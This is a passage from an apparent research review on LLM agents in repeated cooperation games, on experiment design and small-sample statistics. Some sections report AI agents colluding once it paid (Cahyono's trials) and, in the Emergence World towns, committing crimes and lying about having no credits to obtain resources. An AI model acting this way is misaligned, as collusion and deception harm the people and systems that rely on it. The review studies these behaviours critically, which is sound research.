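A known last round can end cooperation without any betrayal or error. The worked chain's assumption that the chance of failure is the same in every round then no longer holds, and stability in the early rounds is almost no evidence of stability in the last ones. For example, if cooperation fails with probability 0.01 in each of the first eight rounds and 0.5 in each of the last two, it has a 0.92 probability of surviving through round eight but only a 0.23 probability of surviving through round ten.

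In the older three-agent public goods games from the first section, Huynh and colleagues saw cooperation collapse in the final rounds, although under cooperative instructions some agents kept contributing while others defected. No such collapse appeared in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, where the models did not know when play would end.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, looked for this collapse in societies of five agents. In each episode every pair played a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds, and agents also saw anonymous records of earlier episodes. As people gain experience of such games, they tend to start defecting in earlier rounds. The models did not always follow this pattern. Some defected early and at random, or switched back and forth.

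The first defection is a poor sign of collapse, because cooperation has collapsed only if it doesn't come back. An agent that defects by chance in 5 per cent of rounds will defect at least once in 40 per cent of ten-round matches, even if it always returns to cooperation.

Jung and colleagues then instructed two of the five agents to cooperate persistently, forgive defections and not exploit the last rounds. Among the small reasoning models, the other three agents cooperated 9 percentage points more and first defected 0.6 rounds later. Among the ordinary models, the other three cooperated 10 percentage points less and first defected 1.4 rounds earlier. Perhaps the ordinary models took advantage of partners who forgave them, but the study doesn't establish this.

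Even the agents with these instructions did not keep cooperating in every case. Gemma agents given them first defected about 6.5 rounds earlier in mixed societies than in societies where everyone had the same instructions. Qwen3-8B agents defected later when reminded that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, but the reminder had less effect on Llama 3.1 8B. All five models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for larger ones.

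### What carries the pattern

How long a pattern lasts depends on where the system stores it. The first row of this table is based mainly on Cahyono's experiments, and the others follow largely from how each kind of system works.

| What carries the pattern | If the payoffs change | If one member is replaced | If the agents' memory is wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| History or notes in the prompt | Often survives | Survives in the members who stay | Ends |
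| Values that an agent is still learning | Fades as the agent learns | May end, if the agent learned to fit its old partner | Ends if the values go too |
| Fixed model weights | Survives, unless the model responds to payoffs | Survives if the newcomer is the same model | Survives |
| Shares of strategies in a population | Changes only if a better strategy is available to copy | Survives if the newcomer plays the same strategy | Survives if each agent keeps its strategy |

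For agents that read their history, the length of their memory can determine how long a pattern lasts. In another small trial with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono stopped the reward and varied how many past episodes the agents could remember. Agents with the full history colluded in 72 per cent of the next ten episodes. Those that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in 24 per cent of the first five and none of the rest, and those that remembered only the last two stopped colluding at once. Without the reward, collusion lasted only while the agents could still read about rewarded episodes.

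Clearing only part of the record had less predictable effects. Deleting the agents' past messages to each other ended GPT-6-Luna's collusion and cut Gemini's to 45 per cent, but left DeepSeek's at 100 per cent. An operator who clears one part of the record may therefore leave the collusion intact.

A longer memory doesn't always protect cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the number of remembered rounds from 0 to 80 in four social dilemmas and reports that longer recall eroded cooperative intent. Memory could protect cooperation in some cases and erode it in others if it reinforces whatever the record contains. A record of rewarded acceptance would then sustain acceptance, while a long record with a few defections would sustain suspicion. For agents that keep a running summary, as Chen's did, the effect could also depend on how the summary is written, since it can turn two isolated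 errors into a lasting judgement about a partner or leave them out.

Reinforcement learners lose a pattern gradually when its reward stops. Under the Q-learning rule from the first section, with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and only one situation, an agent might value cooperating at 1.5 and free-riding at 1. If every reward then drops to zero, each round of cooperation multiplies the value of cooperating by 0.99, and the agent stops preferring it after 41 rounds. A new partner can end the pattern much sooner. Cahyono cites earlier work in which pricing algorithms trained by Q-learning stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had fitted its policy to the partner it had trained with.

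When a deployed language model's memory is wiped, its fixed weights determine what remains. Cahyono's agents went back to rejecting because that was their default under the rule. With DeepSeek, collusion disappeared when both memories were wiped but returned within a few episodes, because the same model still faced the same incentive. To prevent that, an operator has to change the incentive, the rule or the model as well as wipe the memory.

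A pattern of behavior can outlast every agent that started it, because newcomers copy the strategy that is already common. But a strategy that nobody was using before can still displace it. In the model with punishment and abstention, populations of punishers were metastable, meaning that they lasted a long time before contributors who didn't punish replaced them.

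## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

When five copies of a model contribute in every round, we learn little about why. Agents that always contribute would produce the same record, as would agents playing grim trigger and agents that contribute because they expect their copies to do so. These rules lead to different moves only after a player free-rides or a different kind of player joins. Neither happens in a fully cooperative game among copies, so playing 50 rounds instead of ten doesn't help distinguish the rules.

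Huynh and colleagues ran into this problem when inferring strategies from recorded prisoner's dilemma games. They trained a program to recognise four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that scored well and changes one that scored badly. Since the program could give each player only one label, they added every other label that fitted the record. Unbroken mutual cooperation fits three of the four strategies, so a single game can count towards several. The labelling may have changed their conclusions about language. Vietnamese prompts are among those that most often produced constant defection in the main results, but according to the appendix they produced the most unconditional cooperation.

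### Changing what pays

Varying the payoffs is the simplest way to get more information. Huynh and colleagues did this with FAIRGAME, a program that runs language models through repeated games. They extended it from two players to larger groups, recording every member's move and payoff. In the three-player public goods game described earlier, each agent either kept 10 units or contributed them.

| Multiplier | Change in the giver's own payoff | Gain per player if all three contribute |
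|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −6.3 | 1 |
| 2.0 | −3.3 | 10 |
| 2.9 | −0.3 | 19 |

Cooperation rose with the multiplier for all three models, in both English and Vietnamese, which rules out a completely rigid habit. The reason for the rise is less clear. The prompts told the agents to maximise their own payoff and announced that there would be ten rounds, so a player reasoning backwards from the end would keep the 10 units at all three multipliers. Agents that cared about the group, or hoped to encourage the others, would contribute more as a higher multiplier reduced the cost of contributing and increased the benefit.

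A sharper test would use multipliers at which the best choice changes. At a multiplier of 3.3, a contribution of 10 returns 11 to the giver, so even a selfish player should contribute. At 0.9, the group loses by contributing, although each contribution gives the other two players 3 units each. At zero, nobody gets anything back from a contribution, so contributing is as hard to justify as it was in the zero-risk games of *Cooperation Without Adaptation*.

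Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the best choice unchanged, so it tests whether models respond to the size of the numbers alone. Huynh and colleagues multiplied the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10. As the payoffs shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish, Mistral Large tended to become less selfish, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Cooperation rates from games that use different units may therefore not be comparable.

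### Partners whose rules we know

When a model's partners are scripted, an experimenter can calculate the best plan and compare the model's play with it. Suppose a model is told it will play ten rounds of the running five-player example, with a multiplier of 3 and four scripted partners. The table gives the model's total payoff under three plans.

| What the partners do | Always contribute | Never contribute | Best plan |
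|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | 20 | 24 | Never contribute: 24 |
| Never contribute | −4 | 0 | Never contribute: 0 |
| Contribute first, then copy the model's last move | 20 | 2.4 | Contribute nine times, then keep: 20.4 |

An agent with a fixed habit plays the same way in all three rows. A payoff-maximiser contributes only in the last row. An agent that reciprocates also contributes in the first row, but in the second it stops once it sees that nobody else is giving.

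Some groups should be told the partners' rule and others should not. A model that hasn't been told the rule may reasonably keep contributing beside generous partners because they might retaliate if it stopped. If it still contributes after being told that the partners will contribute whatever happens, the risk of retaliation doesn't explain its behavior.

An experimenter can test how agents respond to a free-rider by forcing one agent to free-ride, without replacing anyone in the group. The experimenter lets five agents cooperate for five rounds, saves the history, and continues the game from it in two versions. In one, a program changes one agent's sixth move to free-riding. In the other, play continues normally. Unconditional contributors will behave the same in both versions, while agents using grim trigger will stop contributing for good in the first. The comparison should leave out the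 agent whose move the program changed, because its history now contains a choice it never made.

Groups that mix different models are closer to real use, but their results are harder to interpret. An experimenter can fill five seats with every combination of two models, from five of one to five of the other, and record each model's moves separately. If one model contributes less as the other takes more seats, it may be reacting to the other model's moves or to the other model's name. Hiding which model holds each seat rules out a reaction to the name.

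### Crossing punishment with abstention

The four-choice experiment proposed earlier has what statisticians call a factorial design: it tests every combination of punishment and abstention. Let N, P, A and B be the average outcomes with neither option, punishment only, abstention only and both. Then

main effect of punishment = ½ × [(P − N) + (B − A)]

main effect of abstention = ½ × [(A − N) + (B − P)]

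interaction = (B − A) − (P − N)

A main effect is the change from adding one option, averaged over the cases with and without the other. The interaction is how much abstention changes the effect of punishment, which equals how much punishment changes the effect of abstention.

The evolutionary model from the second section shows why the interaction matters. Contributors and punishers together held the population 86 per cent of the time with both punishment and abstention available, 39 per cent with abstention only and 0 per cent with punishment only. With neither option, free-riders take over, so N is also about 0. Punishment therefore adds nothing when everyone must play and 47 percentage points when players can abstain, which makes the interaction 47 points. The main effect of punishment is the average of these two effects, 23.5 points, which is wrong for both games.

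Now suppose an experimenter runs only the groups with neither option and those with both, and finds a difference of 86 points. Any of these combinations could have produced it:

| Punishment alone adds | Abstention alone adds | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 47 |
| 86 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 86 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | −34 |

An operator would need both options in the first case, only punishment in the second and only abstention in the third. In the last case, a negative interaction may only mean that cooperation was already near its maximum, since two options that each add 60 percentage points can't add 120 together. The group's total earnings are a useful second outcome to measure.

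Adding one option at a time shows the separate effects of punishment and abstention, but not how the two interact. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) used this kind of design for a survival game. Five small open models used energy for every token they generated and earned it by answering questions. An agent that ran out of energy stopped until another agent donated some. In separate versions, the researchers removed discussion, removed memory, halved the number of jobs, allowed sabotage, or made each token use the same amount of energy regardless of model size. They ran each version under a selfish goal and a group goal, with the same five samples of jobs.

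Agents pursuing the group goal donated energy to restart others, sometimes sacrificing their own survival. Hansen and colleagues crossed the goal with every other change, so their design can show whether memory matters more under one goal than the other. It can't show whether memory matters more when agents can't discuss their plans, because no version removed both memory and discussion. Testing every combination would have taken 64 settings instead of 12, which is a good reason to cross only the features that should interact in theory, such as punishment and abstention.

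To test the three explanations, the experiment also needs to vary the model. Large differences between the four averages would favour the explanation based on rules, and large differences between models would favour the one based on habits. To test the third explanation, the experimenter should vary reasoning effort within one model, as in the o3-mini comparison.

### Controls for language models

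A language model responds to a written description of the game, so an experimenter must check whether a result depends on the payoffs or on how the prompt presents them.

| Control | What to compare or record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased rules | Several wordings with identical payoffs | A response to particular phrases |
| Neutral, shuffled labels | Words such as "contribute" against letters that swap meaning and order between runs | A preference for a word or position |
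| Stated goal | No goal, own payoff, group payoff | A different reading of the task |
| Length of the game | Announced, not mentioned, or a known chance of another round | Reasoning from the last round |
| Memory | Full history, recent rounds only, none | Dependence on earlier play |
| Understanding | Separate questions about payoffs | Misread rules |
| Records | Unreadable answers, exact model version, date and settings | Lost data or a changed model |

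In FAIRGAME, cooperation rates differed by up to 29 percentage points between English and Vietnamese prompts when agents were told to be cooperative. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and almost absent for Mistral Large. When told to be selfish, all three models cooperated at most about 2 per cent of the time in either language. The prompt printed in the paper could tell an agent both to be cooperative and to maximise its own payoff, so the language gap may partly reflect how a model resolved that conflict.

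The order of the players also affected how they played. In the prisoner's dilemma, "Agent 1" mostly defected, while "Agent 2" cooperated more often or responded to the other's moves. If an experimenter always puts one model first, this effect will look like a difference between models.

Checking that a model understands the payoffs is especially important when they are losses. In FAIRGAME's prisoner's dilemma, the numbers were penalties, so 2 each was better than 6 each. At the smallest scale, where the penalties were 0.2 and 0.6, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to treat them as rewards when prompted in Vietnamese. A cooperative player who made this mistake would aim for 0.6 each, and the program would record a defection. In a three-player public goods game, a useful check is to ask how much an agent gains, on top of the 10 units it keeps, when the other two contribute theirs. The answer is 13.3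 at a multiplier of 2 and 19.3 at 2.9, so a model can't pass by repeating one memorised figure.

Unreadable answers need their own category. If 60 per cent of all answers are contributions and 10 per cent are unreadable, the true contribution rate could be from 60 to 70 per cent. Missing runs also need an explanation. Huynh and colleagues' table of settings lists ten runs per condition, but their results describe eight for Claude and six for GPT-4o, so readers cannot check whether the missing runs were unusual.

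Developers can update a model while keeping its name, so the experimenter should also alternate between conditions. If all the groups with punishment play in March and all the others in April, the experimenter could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of punishment.

### How the history looks

The format in which agents see the history of play can change the outcome, even when the rules and past moves are the same. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025, *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes through a road network for 40 rounds. In the basic game, each of two routes had one road with a fixed cost of 210 and one whose cost rose by 10 for every agent using it. If the agents split evenly between the routes, each had a total cost of 300.

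A second version added a free shortcut, which turned the game into a social dilemma. An agent that took the shortcut replaced the fixed cost of 210 with a variable cost of at most 180, so it saved at least 30. But if all 18 agents took it, each paid 360.

Goodyear and colleagues varied three features of the history shown to agents, testing all eight combinations. Agents saw either the whole conversation or a summary, either everyone's choices or only their own, and either their payoffs or their regret, meaning how much more they would have earned on the best route. The table gives the average number of agents who took the shortcut.

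| Information in the history | Whole conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

People in the original experiment averaged 14.8, so the same model could look much more or much less responsive to payoffs than people, depending on the format. Averaged over the other features, giving agents a summary instead of the whole conversation added 5.4 agents to the number taking the shortcut, showing regret added 5.7, and hiding the others' choices added 4.1. The features also interacted. When agents saw regret, hiding the others' choices added 7.6 agents with the whole conversation but almost none with the summary, where nearly all 18 were already taking the shortcut.

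GPT-4o agents seem to have avoided the shortcut because they had trouble using the long history, rather than to help one another. In the basic game, which has no dilemma, agents gained nothing by crowding onto one route, yet only about 15 per cent of them were on the emptier route in the whole-conversation formats, compared with about 40 per cent with summaries. An experimenter who used only the first format might have concluded that the agents were helping one another.

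In the second version, however, showing regret revealed to agents how much they had lost by avoiding the shortcut. The formats that showed regret therefore test whether a model uses a hint more than whether it can discover the best route. The study also covers only one network and a model from 2024, and newer models might depend less on format.

### One run per model in Emergence World

An experiment that runs each condition only once can't show how much chance contributes to the results, even if it is otherwise well controlled. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Agents could talk, vote and trade. They could also steal, fight and burn buildings, although the rules prohibited these crimes. They died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. Four towns each used a different model and the fifth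 mixed all four, so each condition had only one town.

| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose quickly until all had died | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 12 |

These runs show that ten Grok agents can die out within four days under rules that ten Claude agents can survive for 15 days, but not how often either happens. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each set-up several times and got broadly consistent outcomes. They don't give the number of repeats, and they publish only one run per town, which they chose as representative. They explicitly decline to rank the models.

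Other reports were less careful. Fortune (2026) described each town as governed by a different AI and credited Claude with a largely stable democracy. Crime in the Gemini town rose throughout the run, yet the OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026) claimed that both Claude and Gemini "maintained order". That report is an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor and doesn't represent its official view. The ranking of the towns also depends on the measure, since the town without crimes had the most verified deceptions. In most of these deceptions, agents asked for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

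The mixed town shows how easy it is to build an explanation on a single run. Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that neighbours who rarely broke rules restrained them. But elsewhere, when praising the two Claude agents' conduct, they call the same mixed population a "high-violation majority". Grok's own town also lasted only four days, so the 4.6 per cent covers just the opening period.

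The argument that a model can become less safe among other models rests partly on Claude going from no crimes to three in the mixed town. One agent committed all three, and the two Claude agents took 8,168 actions between them. The three Gemini agents in that town committed 114, 102 and 3 crimes, so agents running on the same model in the same town can evidently behave very differently, perhaps because of their roles or early experiences. Separating these causes would require running the towns repeatedly with roles assigned at random.

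Emergence AI was also testing its own product in this study. It built the platform, and its *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on* advertises software for coordinating groups of agents. The paper recommends system-level controls that such a company could sell. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and others can check the prompts and logs that the authors have released. But the logs cover one representative run, so they can't show how much the unpublished runs varied.

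### From games to deployed agents

A laboratory game gives an agent a short list of moves and their exact payoffs. A deployed agent often has to notice for itself that its choice affects others, and its instructions may never mention a trade-off. It may have seen the prisoner's dilemma many times in its training text but never the kind of dispute it now faces, such as one over computing time. What the agent stands to gain is not always obvious either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

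Akkil and colleagues argue that short tests of single agents miss behaviour that develops over days or weeks. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the towns with the same models' results in short games, so their study can't show that short games are a poor way to predict how the towns would behave. The towns had also clearly diverged within the first week, which suggests that a shorter test could capture much of the difference between them.

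Exact cooperation rates are unlikely to carry over from games to deployment. If changing the format of the history can change the number of agents using the shortcut from 4.7 to 17.7, a rate measured under one prompt is a poor guide to behavior under another. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over, especially if it appears under every wording and format. For example, a model that takes more from a shared pot when its moves are hidden might do the same with a shared computing budget.

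Researchers could test this with about 20 combinations of model and prompt. They would first measure how much each takes in an ordinary resource game, then publish a ranking of how much they expect each to take in two further tests. In the first test, the same agents would play a game with identical payoffs, described as an office task. In the second, they would do real work with a shared budget, and logs would record what each agent uses. If the ranking fails in the office version, the agents' behavior in the original game probably depended on recognizing it. If the ranking fails only in the real work, the game's payoffs probably left out something that matters there.

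## Statistics for groups that share a history

Six agents that play for 40 rounds make 240 decisions, so ten such groups make 2,400. The decisions within a group aren't independent, because its agents react to the same history. If one agent free-rides in round three, the other five may contribute less for the rest of the game, and one chance event then affects nearly 200 decisions. For an experimenter who wants to know how a new group would behave, the unit of analysis is therefore the run, and the sample size is only ten.

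### How much information ten runs contain

Suppose every decision has variance σ², any two decisions in the same run have correlation ρ, and different runs are independent. The sum of m decisions from one run then has variance mσ² from the decisions themselves and m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives

variance of a run's average = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If the decisions were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative.

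With 240 decisions per run and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 239 × 0.5 = 120.5. The 2,400 decisions therefore carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. If 60 per cent of them are contributions, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, whereas treating every decision as independent would give 2 points.

Doubling the number of rounds in each run leaves the effective sample size at about 20, while doubling the number of runs raises it to 40.

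The formula assumes that all pairs of decisions in a run are equally correlated. In a repeated game, neighbouring rounds usually resemble each other more than distant ones, so ρ has to be an average over all pairs, which is hard to estimate from ten runs. It is simpler to reduce each run to one number, such as the contribution rate in its last ten rounds, and compare those numbers.

Whether games count as independent observations depends on what the agents carry over from one game to the next. In the escape games described earlier, Chen treated each game as a separate observation when the agents remembered nothing from earlier games, and each sequence of games as a single cluster when they did. Some conditions therefore had at least 50 independent observations, while others had only five or ten.

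Shared random inputs can also link runs that look separate. In the collective-risk experiment, Huynh and colleagues used the same ten lottery draws in every condition, and all ten were low. Of the 143 games among identical models that missed the target, 96 ended in catastrophe, compared with the 69 expected from the risk levels. The agents never saw the draws, so their play was unaffected. Huynh and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing expected payoffs.

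### Copies of a model before and after they talk

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of a model remain interchangeable after they interact. Each run had eight copies of the open model Qwen3-122B. The agents had to divide a $10 million community grant between five purposes in one scenario, and a company's $5 million budget for introducing AI in the other. Some agents first read a private brief with data that favoured certain purposes, and some then talked in pairs for 30 rounds.

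The agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to either budget, before and after the games. Drift is the sum of the absolute changes in an agent's five trait scores.

| Briefs | What the agents did for 30 rounds | Runs per scenario | Drift, grant | Drift, AI budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Talked, all eight together | 7 | – | – |
| Two different briefs | Talked in two separate groups | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
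| None | Talked in two separate groups | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Two different briefs | Nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| None | Nothing | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| Two different briefs | Wrote privately | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |

Among agents with two different briefs, those that talked drifted about 0.92 more than those that did nothing, in both scenarios. This is a small difference, about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. Random variation in the answers doesn't explain it, because the gap grew to 1.23 and 1.09 when Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of this variation.

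It is much less clear that social contact caused the drift. Agents that wrote privately, using the same number of model calls, showed about three quarters of the effect. The remaining differences of 0.23 and 0.20 were not statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Much of the drift may come from writing and remembering a lot of text. The study measured questionnaire answers straight after the discussion, so it also doesn't show that a shared history changes how much agents contribute in a game, or that the drift lasts.

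The correlations measured within runs give little support to the title's claim about independence. They were −0.08 and 0.03 when agents talked, and 0.13 and 0.04 when they did nothing. The largest design effect was 1.9, in a condition where the agents never interacted. These estimates are very imprecise because each condition had only five to eight runs. Talking raised the average drift in nearly every run, but that doesn't by itself make agents in the same run more alike than agents in different runs.

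The case for treating the run as the unit of analysis doesn't depend on these correlations, because agents that can influence one another may be dependent even if a small study fails to detect it. In a repeated game the dependence can be extreme. If every group ends with either full contribution or none, the correlation between its members' final moves is 1, and a group of six provides only one independent observation of the final move.

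### Exact permutation tests

An exact permutation test starts by assuming that talking made no difference, so each run would have had the same result in either condition. The experimenter lists every way of dividing the runs into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the difference between the group averages for each. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which the difference is at least as large as the one observed.

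The 13 runs, eight with talking and five without, can be divided into groups of those sizes in 1,287 ways. In the grant scenario, every run with talking had more drift than any run without, and no other division gave as large a difference, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the AI scenario, five divisions gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

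The number of runs limits how small the p-value of a permutation test can be. Six runs can be split between two conditions, three in each, in only 20 ways. Even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, swapping the conditions gives an equally extreme result, so the two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/20.

| Runs per condition | Possible divisions | Lowest two-sided p |
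|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

Zheng and colleagues switched off the part of the system that organised the agents' memories, then compared three runs with talking against three without briefs or talking. In the grant scenario, all three runs with talking had more drift than any of the others, and the exact p-value was 0.10, the smallest possible with three runs per condition. Treating the 24 agents in each condition as independent gave a p-value of 0.00000006 for the same data.

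The floor on p-values also weakens one of their claims about other models. They tested five more models in two scenarios and counted five significant results out of ten, against 0.5 expected by chance. But each condition had only three runs, so none of the ten p-values could have gone below 0.10 with the run as the unit of analysis. Later tests with eight and five runs are better evidence. The effect was clear in both scenarios for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini and in one scenario for Llama-4-Scout, but nearly absent for GPT-4.1-mini.

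A permutation test should match the design of the experiment. When Huynh and colleagues compared prompts at several levels of risk, they reshuffled the labels only among games with the same risk, so that a difference between risk levels could not be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. They used 5,000 random reshuffles instead of listing every possible one. If h of these give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (h + 1)/5,001, where the 1 added to both numbers counts the original arrangement.

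A different version of the test compares Qwen's earnings with those of its partners in the same ten games. If neither side had an advantage, each game's gap in earnings was equally likely to have gone the other way. Ten gaps have 1,024 possible combinations of plus and minus signs, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.001.

### Bootstraps and mixed models

A cluster bootstrap estimates a range for an effect. If there are ten runs, the experimenter draws ten at random with replacement, keeping all the decisions in each run together, and recalculates the effect. After several thousand repetitions, the range is the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated effects.

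These intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few runs. With three runs, the bootstrap can draw only ten different samples and understates the standard error by about 18 per cent. In the AI scenario, comparing eight runs with talking against three without briefs or talking gave an interval of 0.22 to 1.08, which excludes zero, but the exact p-value was 0.0545. For GPT-5.4 mini's five runs with a reliable partner, Chen reports in one place that the interval for the drop in checking excludes zero and in another that it includes zero.

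A bootstrap also can't produce an outcome that is absent from the data. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in all ten of its games at each level of risk, so every resample has a success rate of 100 per cent and the interval has no width. Huynh and colleagues warn that such an interval does not show that the model always behaves this way.

Mixed models are useful when an experiment covers several models and prompts. In a simple version, the contribution rate in a run is

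overall average + effect of the rules + model's deviation + prompt's deviation + run's deviation

The last three terms are random effects, meaning that we treat each as a draw from a distribution and estimate that distribution's spread. Individual decisions add further variation within each run. If the rules affect some models more than others, we also need a term for how far each model's response to the rules departs from the average. Leaving this term out makes the result look more general than it is.

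In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the effect of talking, averaged over the two scenarios, was 0.06 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.20 for GLM-4.7-Flash, 0.73 for Seed-2.0-mini, 0.83 for Llama-4-Scout, 0.91 for Qwen3-122B and 1.47 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The mean is 0.70, and if we treat the six models as a random sample, a simple 95 per cent interval for the average model runs from 0.16 to 1.24. More runs of the same six models would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between models.

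Even that interval is hard to interpret, because nobody draws language models at random. Chen makes this point about the six models in the trust experiment and gives no p-value for language models in general. Experimenters often do better to report each language model separately and use the mixed model only to describe how much they differ. Two or three prompts are also too few to estimate how much prompts vary, so the experimenter should report the result for each one.

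### When runs end at opposite extremes

Suppose contributions average 55 per cent. Every group might be giving about 55 per cent of its tokens, or 55 per cent of groups might be giving everything and the rest nothing. An operator running one group would get mediocre cooperation in the first case and would risk complete failure in the second.

Random variation can easily produce this kind of split. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, populations of the same model developed differently depending on the random seed. Averaging over decisions hides the split, and a standard mixed model fits badly because it assumes that runs cluster around a middle value.

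The experimenter can instead classify each run by its end state. For example, a run might count as cooperative if agents made at least 80 per cent of possible contributions in the last ten rounds. Suppose that 8 of 10 runs with punishment end in cooperation, compared with 3 of 10 runs without it. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 11 cooperative runs as fixed and calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if punishment had no effect.

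There are 167,960 ways to choose which 11 of the 20 runs are cooperative. In 5,860 of them, at least eight of the 11 fall in the punishment condition, and in another 5,860, at least eight fall in the other condition. The two-sided p-value is therefore 11,720/167,960, or about 0.07.

A difference of 50 percentage points between two sets of ten runs is thus only suggestive. One standard method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 74 points. The interval excludes zero although p is above 0.05, because Fisher's test is conservative in small samples. If one more of the ten runs with punishment had been cooperative, p would have been 0.02. If each run had five agents and we counted all 100 agents separately, p would fall well below 0.0001 without any new evidence.

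The 80 per cent threshold is arbitrary, so the experimenter should also plot the final contribution rate of every run. If the rates fall into two clear clusters, any threshold between them classifies the runs the same way. Games with abstention need a separate category for groups in which most agents have abstained, because a group with one contributor and four abstainers has not collapsed in the same way as a group of five free-riders.

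### How long cooperation lasts

A group's end state depends on when observation stops. In the earlier example, where cooperation had a 1 per cent chance of failing each round, most groups were cooperative after 30 rounds and almost none after 1,000. Survival analysis uses the time at which each group collapses, and it can include runs that ended before the group collapsed, which statisticians call censored.

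Suppose an experimenter plans to watch ten cooperating groups for 50 rounds. One group collapses in each of rounds 12, 30 and 40. A technical fault stops four other groups after round 20, and the remaining three are still cooperating at the end. At each collapse, the Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the estimated share surviving so far by the share of groups still under observation that survived that round.

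| Round | Groups under observation | Collapses | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 0.90 × 4/5 = 0.72 |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 0.72 × 3/4 = 0.54 |

An estimated 54 per cent of groups survive all 50 rounds. Counting the interrupted runs as survivors would give 70 per cent, and dropping them would give 50 per cent. Averaging the three known collapse times gives 27 rounds, which badly understates how long cooperation lasts because it leaves out every group that lasted longer. If the risk of collapse is the same in every round, dividing the three collapses by the 312 rounds observed gives a risk of about 1 per cent per round and an average duration of 104 rounds.

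This works only if the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how close it was to collapse. That is probably true when the model provider has a fault, but probably not when quarrelling between agents fills up the model's memory.

A log-rank test can compare two sets of rules. At each collapse, it uses the number of groups still cooperating under each set to calculate how many collapses we would expect under that set if the rules made no difference. It then adds up the differences between the observed and expected numbers. With few runs, the experimenter can get the p-value by reshuffling the rule-set labels.

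The definition of collapse should also require several bad rounds in a row. If time to collapse is measured only from when a group begins to cooperate, and punishment helps weaker groups reach that point, the cooperating groups with and without punishment are no longer comparable. Punishment could then appear to make cooperation less durable because the groups cooperating under it include more weak ones. Starting every condition from copies of the same saved histories, as Cahyono did, avoids this problem.

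### When nothing happens

If no group leaves a cooperative state in 30 runs, the probability of leaving could still be above zero. Let p be the probability that a group leaves during a run. The chance of seeing no exits is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 9.5 per cent, so 9.5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper limit on p. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this limit and here gives 10 per cent. Bringing the limit below 1 per cent takes 299 runs without an exit. For the ten Gemini games at one level of risk, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 26 per cent on the failure rate.

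The limit applies only to runs of the same length. If 30 runs last 50 rounds each and the risk of exit is constant, an exit rate of 0.2 per cent per round is compatible with seeing no exits. At that rate, 86 per cent of groups would leave the state within 1,000 rounds, so it could still be metastable.

Claims that a rule has no effect need similar care. A p-value above 0.05 may only mean that there were too few runs. In an equivalence test, the experimenter first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 10 percentage points. The rule counts as having no important effect only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for its effect lies entirely between −10 and 10. If the standard deviation across runs is 20 points, about 70 runs per condition give an 80 per cent chance of passing this test when the rule truly has no effect.

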